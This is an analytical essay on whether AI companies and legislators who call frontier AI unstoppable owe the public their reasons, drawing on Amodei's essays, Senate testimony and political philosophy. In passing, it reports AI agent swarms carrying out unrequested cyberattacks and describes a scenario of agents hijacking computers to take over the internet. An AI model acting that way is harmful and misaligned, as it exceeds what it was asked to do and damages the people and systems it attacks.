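# Do organisations that say a powerful technology cannot be stopped owe the public their reasons?

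## What "it cannot be stopped" can mean, and who says it

An inevitability claim is a statement that people will develop a technology no matter what anyone decides, or no matter what the speaker decides. Such claims are common in discussions of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Executives of the companies that build these models make such claims, as do the companies' suppliers and some of the legislators who oversee the companies. Many of the same people warn that the technology is dangerous. The inevitability claim matters because that danger gives people no reason to try to stop the work if nobody can stop it.

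Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for example, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He gave three brief reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He then argued that developers should nevertheless slow down.

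A sentence like this has two uses, and one is to help explain why the company builds powerful AI at all. On Amodei's account, a sizable number of actors can build it, so a great deal depends on how they do so, and a careful company near the front can lead the others to adopt better practices. That account would be much weaker if a general halt were possible. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy also needs the premise that careful operation can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

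The other use is to rule out a policy. Amodei goes on to outline legislation with five elements, none of which is a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quoted the sentence a day later and rejected it. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Work would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

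The two uses depend on different facts. If other companies would carry on without Anthropic, that may be enough to explain why it builds AI. But a pause by law or treaty is ruled out only if no government or group of governments could bring one about. Someone can accept the explanation and still think a pause is worth trying.

### Four questions about the claim

The meaning of "it cannot be stopped" depends on what people would have to stop. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, prepared for a Senate hearing, Dally (2023) wrote, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Nvidia's business is mostly built around the chips that AI runs on. Dally supported his claim with facts about software that already exists: researchers publish their algorithms, anyone can send a program across the world in a moment, and many tools and models are open to all. He treated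 the next generation of very large models separately, asking for special care so that companies do not "unleash models before they are safe". Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a further case, and the spread of existing programs is little evidence that anyone must build it.

The claim also depends on who would stop. Amodei ends his sentence by saying in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". So one company can stop, and the stop he calls infeasible must be one by everyone, or by enough others to make a difference. Two other pieces consider what a single country could do. The newsletter essay *America First* assumes that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could therefore set the pace alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes jurisdiction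 in its definition, under which a rule applies to AI above a stated level of capability, either in the United States or internationally. It suggests that domestic rules could come first and a wider agreement later.

Claims of inevitability also tend to leave out the time span. A blogger complains in *On Inevitability* (2026) that the bare word covers the entire future of humanity, over which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. This makes it easy to slide from "this will happen some day" to "we may as well do it now". The blogger instead calls a technology "n-inevitable" if it will arrive within n years regardless of what people do. Superintelligence might be 100-inevitable without being 10-inevitable, in which case a ten-year delay would be possible. Proposed delays vary in length. A 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful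 than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, while Lifland thinks safety needs many years. An argument that a permanent ban would fail does not settle whether any of these delays is possible.

"Cannot" is the most ambiguous word in the claim. It can mean that nobody has the physical means to stop the technology, that no company or country could bear the losses from stopping, or that governments lack the authority, the agreement or the means of checking on one another that stopping would require. Often it means only that people will not choose to stop, which is a prediction about a decision they could still make differently.

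Speakers from the industry disagree even on the physical and economic readings. Dally told the senators that no nation or company controls a "chokepoint" to AI development. Seven weeks earlier, Amodei had told the same subcommittee that AI production does have bottlenecks, from the machines that make semiconductors to the chips themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of that hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Amodei was talking about securing supply chains, not halting AI, but a bottleneck useful for one might also be useful for the other. The blogger quoted above sees a similar bottleneck in the few companies that can push the frontier forward, by spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and asks how anything so centralised could be inevitable.

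The claim that people will not choose to stop is the reading that events can most easily contradict. In January 2026 Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". The news site Quartz summarised his thesis as saying that the prize is too large for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it down. By September he was proposing that the whole industry slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Responding favourably is easy and does not itself slow anything, but one would not expect it from people whom nothing could persuade to slow down.

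### A certain claim and a disputed one

The four questions are easiest to see at work on a pair of statements. Both pass in ordinary debate as "AI cannot be stopped".

| | "Nobody can recall released software" | "No coalition could delay frontier training by two years" |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Use of models and code already in public hands | Training of the next, larger models |
| Who would stop it | Anyone, including the original developer | Governments and companies acting together |
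| For how long | For good | Two years |
| What "cannot" means | Physical: copies sit on machines that nobody controls as a group | Political: states would not agree, or would cheat |

The statement about released software is almost certainly true if "released" means that other people hold copies. Amodei told the senators in 2023 that a company running a model on its own machines can watch how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model does. Once a model goes out in an uncontrolled manner, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." At the same hearing, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked for a law to force rule-breaking systems off the market. Such a law could work well against a model that its developer hosts, but rather badly against one that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

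The statement about a coalition is a forecast about diplomacy and enforcement, and informed people dispute it. Lifland thinks an international deal is worth seriously attempting. Amodei lists coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps in his plan for slowing down, and warns that their compliance would be hard to verify. The fact that copies of old models are widespread would not settle this dispute.

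The confusion usually begins when a speaker points to copies that nobody can recall. The listener agrees, and then carries that agreement over to training runs that have not begun. If the inability to recall copies bears on those runs at all, it is a reason to consider stopping them, because the time to decide about an irreversible step is before taking it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told the senators that an immediate remedy for the misuse of open models was to avoid releasing more of them, since very few companies were able to make them.

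### Halting and slowing

Halting means that specified actors stop developing a specified kind of technology for a specified time. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping development. Amodei distinguishes the two. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He uses it to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they are. In November he called a pause infeasible and, in the next sentence, said that developers need to slow down.

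That is consistent, but slowing and halting differ less than they seem to. If progress runs at half speed for four years, the field ends up where two years at full speed would have taken it, which is also where it would be if everyone had stopped for two years and then worked normally for two. Running at a fraction f of normal speed for T years produces a delay of (1 − f) × T years, and a halt is the case where f is zero. Anyone who thinks the world can slow AI but cannot halt it should therefore explain what changes as f approaches zero. They could answer that a slower industry still earns revenue, delivers benefits and produces models for safety researchers to study. But the fear that rivals will overtake applies to a slowdown as well as to a halt, and grows with the length of the delay.

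The arithmetic also assumes that everything slows together. In practice a developer can stop one activity while the rest carry on, and then the label "pause" may promise more than it delivers. Lifland's group has modelled several measures of this kind:

- Delaying one large training run by six weeks while research continues, as Anthropic has said it will do, puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks that this is a slight underestimate.
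- Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research, if a company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.
- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, on generous assumptions about how early and how widely it applied, would put off those two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months.

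These are medians from wide distributions, and a different model could shift them considerably, but their order is still informative. A literal halt to one training run gains less time than a speed limit on the use of new models. Showing that a halt is out of reach therefore doesn't address a proposal to slow down. It also means that a speaker who announces a pause may have slowed down very little.

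### The older idea behind the phrase

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Historians who study where technologies come from mostly reject it, and find that people make choices at every stage. In the early 1990s, the political scientist Bruce Bimber showed that writers were using the label for three distinct views.

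One view is that history follows laws, so the present state of technology and the laws of nature allow only one future, and society has to adapt to it whatever anyone wants. Another is that technology seems to run by itself when people judge everything by efficiency and productivity and stop asking ethical or political questions, but they adopted those standards and could give them up. A third is that even careful people cannot foresee what their inventions will do, so the results escape their control. Bimber thought that only the first view should be called determinism.

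Company statements tend to use the language of historical laws, but the reasons they give are closer to what Bimber calls norms. The word "inevitable" suggests a law of nature. But Amodei also writes, in bold type, that how risky AI turns out to be is largely up to its builders and the societies that govern it, which nobody who believed in laws of history could write. He treats it as fixed that somebody will build the technology, but not how they will build it. Even the fixed part depends on governments and companies wanting to get there first. That is close to Bimber's norms, with competitive advantage in place of efficiency. The fit is imperfect because parties to a race may keep running even if each would prefer that everyone stop. The sense based on unintended consequences appears more often in warnings about AI than in claims that nobody can stop it.

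The sense matters because each one calls for a different reply. Nobody can do anything about a law of history, but people can try to change norms and incentives through politics. Karpf accepts that emerging technologies follow the money, but argues that regulation shapes where the money is, so "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." Complaints about the law-like vocabulary are older than the present industry. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) attacked talk of "ineluctable forces" in writing about the coming century.

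### The claim in the US Senate

The fullest study of how such talk enters lawmaking is *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026). It examines six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes, looking for ideas about AI that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. The three themes she found were that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values.

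Leach gives two different figures for the number of witnesses. She reports 21 in her account of the method, but writes in her findings that industry supplied "ten of sixteen". Her appendix lists 21 names. She labels eight of them simply as technology industry and three as both industry and research, and two more had left the industry. Industry therefore supplied between 8 and 13 of the 21 witnesses, or 38 to 62 percent, depending on whether the last two groups are counted. That is a large share, but Leach's statement that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is too strong.

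Dally's genie is her leading example of the inevitability theme, and she presents it as part of an argument that legislation to limit the spread of AI is neither possible nor desirable. Dally's written testimony is milder. He supported licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, and he used the genie to argue that regulation needs every major power to take part "or it will not be effective". That is still a demanding condition, because a legislator who took it literally would have to wait for China before passing anything. The companion claim that nobody holds a chokepoint suits a company that wants to keep selling chips abroad.

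Leach quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image: "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". She places the remark in the first hearing, held on 16 May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Dally testified four months later, so Booker cannot have picked up the phrase from his testimony. Senators may have absorbed the idea from industry witnesses or the press, or they may have already held it. A thematic analysis of transcripts can show that both groups talked alike, but not who persuaded whom. Leach also gives representative examples and no counts, so her study does not establish how often anyone made the claim, how common it is in other legislatures, or whether it is true.

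Leach's most striking example is the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal. In July 2023 he said of the experts who wanted to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach concludes that belief in inevitability had led him to give up on laws that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record supports only part of this. Blumenthal did speak that day of "an inexorable flow of development", and he dismissed the pause during an exchange about jobs for American workers, without asking the witnesses about it. But he had opened the hearing by suggesting a new regulatory agency, independent testing, and licences for companies engaged in high-risk development.

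He ruled it out while chairing a hearing whose stated purpose was to write rules for AI. His reason was that AI had become a gold rush in which "there are no rules, and everybody's trying to get to the gold".

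## Whether reasons are owed: the case for and against

Blumenthal's remark about the gold rush was a reason, if a short one. Whether he owed the public a longer one, and whether the companies at his hearings do, depends on what it means to owe reasons. People use the phrase for at least four duties:

- to have reasons for the claim before making it
- to publish those reasons, so that other people can examine them
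- to answer objections from people who have examined them
- to revise the claim, or withdraw it, when the facts change

A speaker can meet one of these and fail another. A company might have excellent grounds and never publish them, or publish a long document and ignore every reply to it. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) see the second kind of problem in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, an 84-page statement of the values the company wants its models to have. They credit Anthropic with making its intentions easier to read than many rivals do. But Anthropic also interprets the document, revises it and decides how it applies, so outsiders can read the reasons and still have no way to make an objection count.

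The duty to revise is hard to check without a record of what the speaker said before, but Amodei's record is unusually full. In January 2026 he wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a short blog post, records that in June his company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown. He said he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. These are good reasons to want a slowdown, but they don't bear on whether one is possible, which was the subject of his January statement.

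An organisation can also revise its position in a way that suits it. Klaassen and Schroeder report that in early 2026 Anthropic walked back what it had presented as a binding commitment to stop developing certain dangerous models, even if that meant falling behind rivals. Amodei writes in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Given the earlier reversal, a reader may want to know what evidence would convince the company of that, and who else would get to judge.

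### The argument from power

Philosophers who ask who owes reasons to whom have mostly written about the state. John Rawls held that citizens exercise political power properly only when they sincerely believe that others could reasonably accept the reasons they offer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* summarises this family of views as holding that a coercive law is justified to a public if and only if each member of that public has sufficient reason to endorse it. Those reasons may differ from member to member. Gerald Gaus, who worked in the same tradition, held that a reason counts only if it survives "acute and sustained criticism by others" and still holds up when new facts come in.

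Gaus's test judges how good a reason is. Although it sounds like a duty to answer objections and revise, a reason can pass it without anyone holding a debate. Rawls expected reasonable citizens to be willing to offer each other justifications. But under the encyclopedia's formula, a law can be justified to people who have never heard the case for it, provided they would accept that case if they were better informed and reasoning well. A company could use this formula to avoid publishing its reasons, by saying that a well-informed public would agree that nobody can stop AI.

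In *The Justification of Basic Rights*, the German philosopher Rainer Forst (2017) starts from the premise that people are equals and that nobody has a natural authority to make rules for the rest. To subject people to an order that nobody can justify to them as equals is to dominate them. Each person therefore has a right to justification, and everyone has a duty to justify the rules they want others to live under. Forst thinks this requires real procedures in which the people subject to the rules can take part, as well as anyone's best judgment of what they could accept. Critics have asked how far he would take this, since a woman who fights off an attacker surely need not explain herself to him first. For a single act like that, it may be enough to have a justification without giving it. That is much less plausible for arrangements that last for decades and that people ought to be able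 to change.

Rawls and Forst were thinking mainly about laws. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, carries the argument over to private power. As Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, sets it out, it has roughly five steps:

1. Power is the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you.
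2. Even in good hands, such power is in tension with individual liberty, with equality between citizens and with a community's control over its own affairs.
3. The holder therefore has to show what the power is for, that they use it in the right way, and that they have the right to use it.
4. Where the stakes are high and the holder governs people, the people who authorise the power must be able to tell whether the holder uses it in the right way and has the right to it.
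5. They cannot tell unless the holder can explain its decisions to them.

Lazar concludes that the powerful owe an explanation to the whole political community as well as to the individuals a decision affects. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to follow it. The powerful need not explain every decision unprompted, but they must be able to when asked. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record of the draw. Although the town did choose them, nobody can confirm it, so their orders give a passer-by no reason to obey.

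On this view, a company could be correct that AI cannot be stopped and still wrong people by acting on that belief without sharing its reasons. This follows the same logic as Lazar's remark that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator.

Lazar was writing about systems that score credit, filter speech and choose what people read. His argument extends to inevitability claims only if a company building frontier AI exercises the kind of power he describes and offers inevitability as a reason for doing so. Anthropic does offer that reason, since Amodei's account of why the company exists depends on many others being able to build powerful AI. It is less clear that building frontier AI involves the relevant kind of power. Lazar defines governing as settling and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. A company does this when it decides which requests its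 model will refuse. But when it decides to train a more capable model, it may change the prospects of billions of people without setting a rule for any of them. Lazar's most demanding standards may not apply to that decision, although he thinks that power over others always needs some justification.

### O'Sullivan and Karpf

James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, applies the argument from power directly to AI companies. He argues that executives talk about AI as if it were a natural force, and that this hides the decisions about money and infrastructure that make one future more likely than another. When tech leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He thinks that once people accept that the technology is coming, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and, without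 noticing, leave the decision to a small group of technologists.

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, wants the public to make the decisions, not just hear the reasons for them. He suggests citizens' assemblies with real authority, a requirement that developers demonstrate a system is safe before deploying it, and international limits on the most dangerous research. In response to the objection that the subject is too technical for the public, he argues that people debate transport policy without understanding combustion engines.

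His evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. He shows that companies gain when people believe the technology is inevitable, and then treats the question of who gains as more fundamental than whether the technology is coming. But a claim can benefit the person who makes it and still be true. He also complains that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. That complaint is much weaker than it was a year ago, because AI has since started to accelerate its own development. His democratic argument doesn't depend on it, though, because if very capable AI is close, it matters more who decides about it.

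Karpf makes a similar criticism of Amodei's September essay but grants him more. He thinks Amodei's concern about the risks is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and Amodei was not worried enough to delay that. He also thinks nobody can read the essay neutrally, because whether readers see responsible leadership or salesmanship in it depends on whether they trust Amodei. That is a good argument for giving reasons in a form that readers can check without first deciding whether they trust the author.

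Karpf doesn't believe that publication would be enough. Amodei had proposed placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company, and compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and backs the requirement with the threat of heavy fines. He thinks evaluators who sit at a company's desks and earn a fraction of its salaries would end up applying for jobs there, and would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse. Amodei had written in the same essay that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", so the two men agree that the public has some claim on the companies, but they disagree about whether the industry can be left to decide how to honour it.

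### States, firms and forecasts

Companies can object that public justification is a standard for states, since Rawls tied it to coercion and AI companies cannot imprison anyone. Later philosophers have widened the standard. Gaus applied it to the moral demands people make on one another, whether or not anybody enforces them, and others have extended the idea of coercion to cover social structures. Lazar thinks the demands on the state are heavy because it governs people and the stakes are high, so anyone else who governs people when the stakes are high should face similar demands.

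The public justification tradition poses a harder problem for critics of the companies, because many of its members also hold a presumption in favour of liberty. Stanley Benn wrote that the burden of justification "falls on the interferer". A law that halted AI development would interfere with developers, while declining to pass one would seem to interfere with nobody. On that reading, the people who want a halt owe the public their reasons, and a company could say "it cannot be stopped" without giving any. The reading fails only if the developers are interfering with other people, for example by putting them in danger. The argument from power is therefore not enough on its own, and its defenders also need to address risk.

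A company might also say that it is only making a forecast, and that a meteorologist who predicts rain does not make it rain. But a frontier company's forecast is partly about its own behaviour, and other people make decisions based on it. In *Noumenal Power*, Forst locates power in what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the "space of reasons". On this view, someone has power over you when they can change the considerations on which you act. A legislator who becomes convinced that a pause is impossible stops weighing it against the alternatives, so whoever convinced her has exercised that kind of power. She has grounds for complaint if they relied on their reputation alone, but not if they gave her evidence that she could check.

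In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) argues that claims of inevitability carry a weight when they come from the head of an AI company that they would not carry from an anonymous blogger. The paper compares two essays that Altman and Amodei published in the autumn of 2024, and finds that both men present advanced AI as historically inevitable while saying they cannot foretell the future. A chief executive's authority comes from the company's technical capacity and capital, and unlike a government, a chief executive is not formally accountable to voters. Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett acknowledges that a close reading cannot show whether audiences believed them. Barkett also writes that such visions leave out the alternatives and never argue against them, but Amodei's 2026 essays mention the option of a pause and give reasons for rejecting it.

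### The argument from risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has asked when one person may expose another to danger. He begins with a presumption that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, which sufficiently good reasons can override. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. Anyone who exposes people to a serious risk without their consent owes them a justification.
2. Frontier AI development exposes people to serious risks.
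3. Most of those people have not consented.
4. Developers therefore owe them a justification.
5. If part of the justification is that AI would arrive anyway, developers owe the grounds for that claim too.

The companies can hardly deny the second premise. In September, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents that was more capable but behaved just as badly could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, and that this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

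The first premise may seem too strong, since drivers put pedestrians at risk every day and nobody expects them to explain why. Hansson's answer is that a risk is acceptable when it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. We accept the danger from each other's cars, for example, and in return we all get to travel. AI fits this pattern badly in that a handful of companies make the decisions while everybody bears the risk. It may fit better in that the people exposed could also benefit. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he points out that not building it would deprive people of such benefits.

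Perhaps that is enough to make the risk acceptable. But people can't judge whether an arrangement benefits them unless they know what would happen without it, and an inevitability claim is a claim about what would happen without it. If powerful AI will arrive by 2030 whatever anyone does, the choice is between careful and careless builders, but if the world could wait ten years and use them to make the technology safer, the same risk looks much harder to defend. Whether a true inevitability claim would excuse the builder is a separate moral question.

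Nobody could get the consent of all eight billion people, and a rule requiring it would forbid power stations as well as AI. Societies usually let legislatures decide on everyone's behalf instead, and companies can fairly say that they operate within the laws those legislatures have made. That answer is weaker when the same companies tell legislators that stopping the technology, one of the main options, is not worth considering.

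People sometimes sensibly accept risks without an explanation. Most patients would rather have a medicine that works than one whose workings a doctor can explain. Lazar replies that this is reasonable in medicine because researchers can measure results in trials, patients have grounds for trusting their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same outcome. Claims about the future of AI mostly lack these features. Nobody can test them in a controlled trial, and the people making them often stand to gain from an outcome that would hurt their listeners.

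This argument applies to fewer people than the argument from power. It covers those who create the risk, and perhaps those who supply them with the means. It does not cover a columnist who writes that AI is unstoppable, because she is not training a model.

### The argument from assertion

Another argument for owing reasons rests on the act of assertion, rather than on power or danger. In the philosopher Robert Brandom's account, a person who asserts something invites others to rely on the claim and repeat it, and takes responsibility for defending it if challenged. If she cannot defend it, she should withdraw it. People have challenged the assertion that AI cannot be stopped, so whoever makes it should support it or take it back. Jürgen Habermas similarly held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person who makes a legitimate claim on others must submit it to their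 criticism.

This applies to everybody, but it is not very demanding. A speaker need not publish anything until someone asks, and she can also make a weaker claim. Amodei's sentence begins with "I continue to think", which commits him to less than a statement of fact would, though people can still ask him why he thinks it.

Sanford Goldberg, who has written on assertion, agrees that a speaker needs adequate evidence, but he thinks how much is adequate depends partly on what speaker and audience expect of each other. In subjects where informed people persistently disagree, such as philosophy and politics, audiences do not take every assertion as a guarantee of knowledge. The future of AI is one of those subjects, so an executive may put forward a disputed forecast without proof. But it would be unfair for the executive to then let a legislator rely on that forecast as an established fact.

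A duty to give reasons needs a limit, because nobody could ever finish if every reason needed another to support it. Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause, and each is a claim that somebody could challenge. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without trying to argue, that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job. Brandom sets a limit by letting a claim stand until someone has grounds for doubting it. By that standard, Amodei can assume that AI has large benefits, since few of his critics deny it, but he must defend the claim that companies can build superintelligent AI safely on anything like the present schedule, because Lifland and others have given reasons to doubt it.

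Some will object that a firm may hold opinions like anyone else. Nothing in Brandom's account forbids it to hold or express them, but ordinary people also get asked why they hold their opinions. The duty to give reasons is a moral one, so a company that fails to meet it deserves criticism and perhaps disbelief, but does not lose its right to speak.

### Secret grounds and common knowledge

Some of the grounds for claiming that a technology cannot be stopped may be secret. A company knows how quickly its own methods are improving, but publishing that would help competitors. Officials may also have told it what they believe Chinese laboratories can do, which it might be a crime to publish. Lazar considers a similar objection about search engines and other systems that may need some secrecy to work.

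This excuses an organisation only to the extent that its case rests on secrets, and usually little of it does. Outsiders already use public evidence to argue about how many companies can train frontier models and whether inspectors could detect a large training run. Amodei's three stated reasons contain nothing confidential. For the rest, Lazar's standard is useful because it requires that citizens know enough to tell whether the holder of power is using it properly, but not every technical detail. A company can describe the kind of evidence it is withholding and how much its conclusion depends on that evidence. It can also show the evidence to an outsider authorised to see it. Evaluators with the access Amodei proposes might fill this role, if they were independent enough to satisfy Karpf.

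Secrecy, then, can at most excuse an organisation from publishing its reasons. The organisation must still have grounds for its claim, and must stop repeating the claim if those grounds no longer hold. Listeners need not give much weight to evidence they cannot see.

Another defence is that everyone knows AI can't be stopped, so doubters should make their case first. This is partly right, because speakers can normally take common knowledge for granted. But they can't once informed people have given reasons for doubt, as they have here. Amodei himself no longer holds the part of his January claim about slowing down.

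Widespread belief is also poor evidence if the believers have been taking their cue from one another. Leahy and Gabe discussed pauses and moratoriums with AI safety people, investors, business peers and politicians. They say that too many of them thought it would be great if progress towards human-level AI stopped, but considered that infeasible, so they would advocate something milder and avoid looking extreme. Leahy and Gabe give no numbers, and the people they talked to are not a random sample. But if the pattern is common, some of the apparent agreement that AI cannot be stopped comes from people who would welcome a halt but keep quiet because they think too few others would. Their silence adds to the impression that a halt has no support. A poll of such people would show a strong consensus that nobody can stop AI, but that consensus would partly result from their silence.

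### Do people who say AI can be halted owe the same?

Campaigners for a halt also make a claim, so the argument from assertion applies equally to them. The argument from risk may apply as well. A halt would delay whatever cures AI might bring, and if only some countries observed it, the others might take the lead. If campaigners won a halt by overstating how well it would work, they would have exposed other people to those losses. A government that imposed a halt would owe the public a full justification under Benn's rule, because it would clearly be interfering.

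How much explanation an organisation owes seems to depend much more on who it is than on which side it takes. If Lifland's forecasting group announced that AI cannot be stopped, it would owe an argument, but it would still have no frontier model to train. If Anthropic announced that the world could easily pause AI, it would owe at least as much explanation as it does today, because it would have the same inside knowledge and the same effect on legislators. It might even have a financial motive. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, the blogger worries about sounding too cynical but says that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since the revenue would continue.

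The claim that nobody can stop AI needs different support from the claim that it can be stopped. The first covers every coalition and every method, so a single workable plan would refute it. Anyone making the second claim needs only one such plan, but the plan should cover who would stop, for how long, and how anyone would detect cheating. A campaigner who says that we could stop AI tomorrow if we wanted to has not supplied that plan, and owes as much of an answer as an executive who says AI cannot be stopped.

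Lifland's position is more careful than either. He claims that an attempt at a halt is worth making, not that it will succeed, and his plan allows for the possibility that talks with China fail. The attempt is worth making if the value of success, multiplied by its probability, is greater than the value of what is given up by trying. If success would be worth twenty times what is given up, any chance better than one in twenty is enough.

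So saying that a halt is unlikely doesn't adequately answer Lifland. His opponents have to argue that the chance is tiny, that success would be worth little, or that the attempt would do a lot of harm, perhaps by letting a rival get ahead during the talks. Lifland, in turn, has to give some reason why the chance is not tiny. People on both sides often skip this step and argue about whether a halt is "realistic", which could mean almost any probability.

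### What makes the duty heavier

High stakes raise the standard of evidence for everyone in the debate. The other considerations separate one speaker from another.

A company with private information about the technology is often the only party that can publish it. Listeners also tend to assume that the company's forecasts draw on this information, even when they rest on public sources. A company that wants to benefit from that assumption should say which parts of its forecast come from inside knowledge. If it has a financial interest in a claim, listeners have one less reason to accept the claim on trust. The claim may still be true, but the company has to support it with evidence that others can check.

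Influence on policy matters because a claim made to lawmakers can affect the law, unlike a remark over dinner. Dally's written statement that nobody controls a chokepoint went to senators who were deciding what laws to write. Lazar's argument applies directly to Blumenthal, because he holds public office and voters authorised him to use its powers. His constituents cannot judge his decision to dismiss a pause unless they know why he made it, and they cannot tell from "gold rush" whether he thinks a law would be unenforceable or merely unpopular.

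Power over the outcome probably adds the most to the case for owing reasons, because a company near the front of the field can settle some of the uncertainty in its own forecast. A chief executive such as Amodei can state on what terms his company would join a halt, whether it would stop if its main rivals did, and what verification it would accept. He cannot prove anything about the Chinese government's intentions, and it would be unreasonable to ask him to. Only the companies can answer the questions about their own conduct, and if several did, the public would know a good deal more about whether a halt is possible.

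The duty is strongest, then, for a company that builds frontier AI and says the technology cannot be stopped, either to explain why it builds it or to argue against a law. The company should have grounds for the claim and publish them in a form that a competent citizen can follow. It should also answer the serious objections and say in advance what evidence would change its position. Lazar requires only that the powerful be able to explain themselves when asked, but people have been asking these companies since at least the open letter of 2023. The three arguments do not oblige a company to convince everybody, or to stop work until it has. O'Sullivan would give the public the decision itself, which needs a further argument about who should control technology.

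The duty to give reasons is weakest for someone with no stake in AI and no special knowledge of it who says in conversation that it can't be stopped. That person should still have some reason for thinking so, and if a friend asks for it, should either give it or stop making the claim.

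## Telling an argument from an assertion, with company statements as examples

A company can publish thousands of words about why it builds AI without giving any reason to think that nobody could stop the technology. To check whether a statement gives such a reason, a reader needs some idea of what an argument contains. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave a widely used list of the parts of an argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), and the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton later worked out who has to answer whom when somebody challenges a claim.

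### The parts of an argument

In Toulmin's own example, someone claims that a man called Harry is a British subject, on the grounds that he was born in Bermuda. A warrant links the grounds to the claim, in this case the general rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. If a listener doubts the rule, the speaker can produce its backing, which here is the nationality laws. The rule has exceptions, so a careful speaker adds a qualifier ("presumably") and a rebuttal, which states when the claim would fail. For example, Harry's parents might both have been foreigners, or he might have become an American.

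An inevitability claim with all six parts might look like this:

- Claim: governments could not halt frontier training for two years.
- Grounds: several rival states want powerful AI, and no inspectors can enter their data centres.
- Warrant: states do not give up something so valuable unless they can check that their rivals have given it up too.
- Backing: the history of arms control.
- Qualifier: probably.
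- Rebuttal: unless someone finds a reliable way to monitor chips from outside.

This argument may be bad, but a critic can see how to challenge it, for instance by finding a treaty that held without inspections. The critic can also see that better monitoring should make the speaker reconsider. Neither is possible with the bare assertion "AI cannot be stopped", because it contains no reasons to examine.

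Speakers usually leave out the warrant because it seems too obvious to mention, but in this debate people often disagree about it. For example, nearly everyone accepts that AI companies have rivals, but people disagree about whether that makes stopping impossible or only expensive.

### Who has to answer next

Walton distinguished the burden of persuasion from the evidential burden. Someone who sets out to persuade others of a thesis carries the burden of persuasion from start to end. The evidential burden moves back and forth. Once the persuader has given a reasonable argument, the opponent must find fault with it or accept the conclusion for now. If the opponent does find fault, the evidential burden returns to the persuader.

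The kind of argument determines what a critic must do to shift the burden of proof back. An executive's forecast about AI is persuasive largely because of the executive's expertise, and Walton listed questions that anyone may put to an expert, including whether the person is an expert in the relevant field, what evidence the opinion rests on, whether other experts agree, and whether this one is trustworthy. Asking for the evidence is enough to oblige the expert to reply, but a critic who alleges bias should offer some evidence of it.

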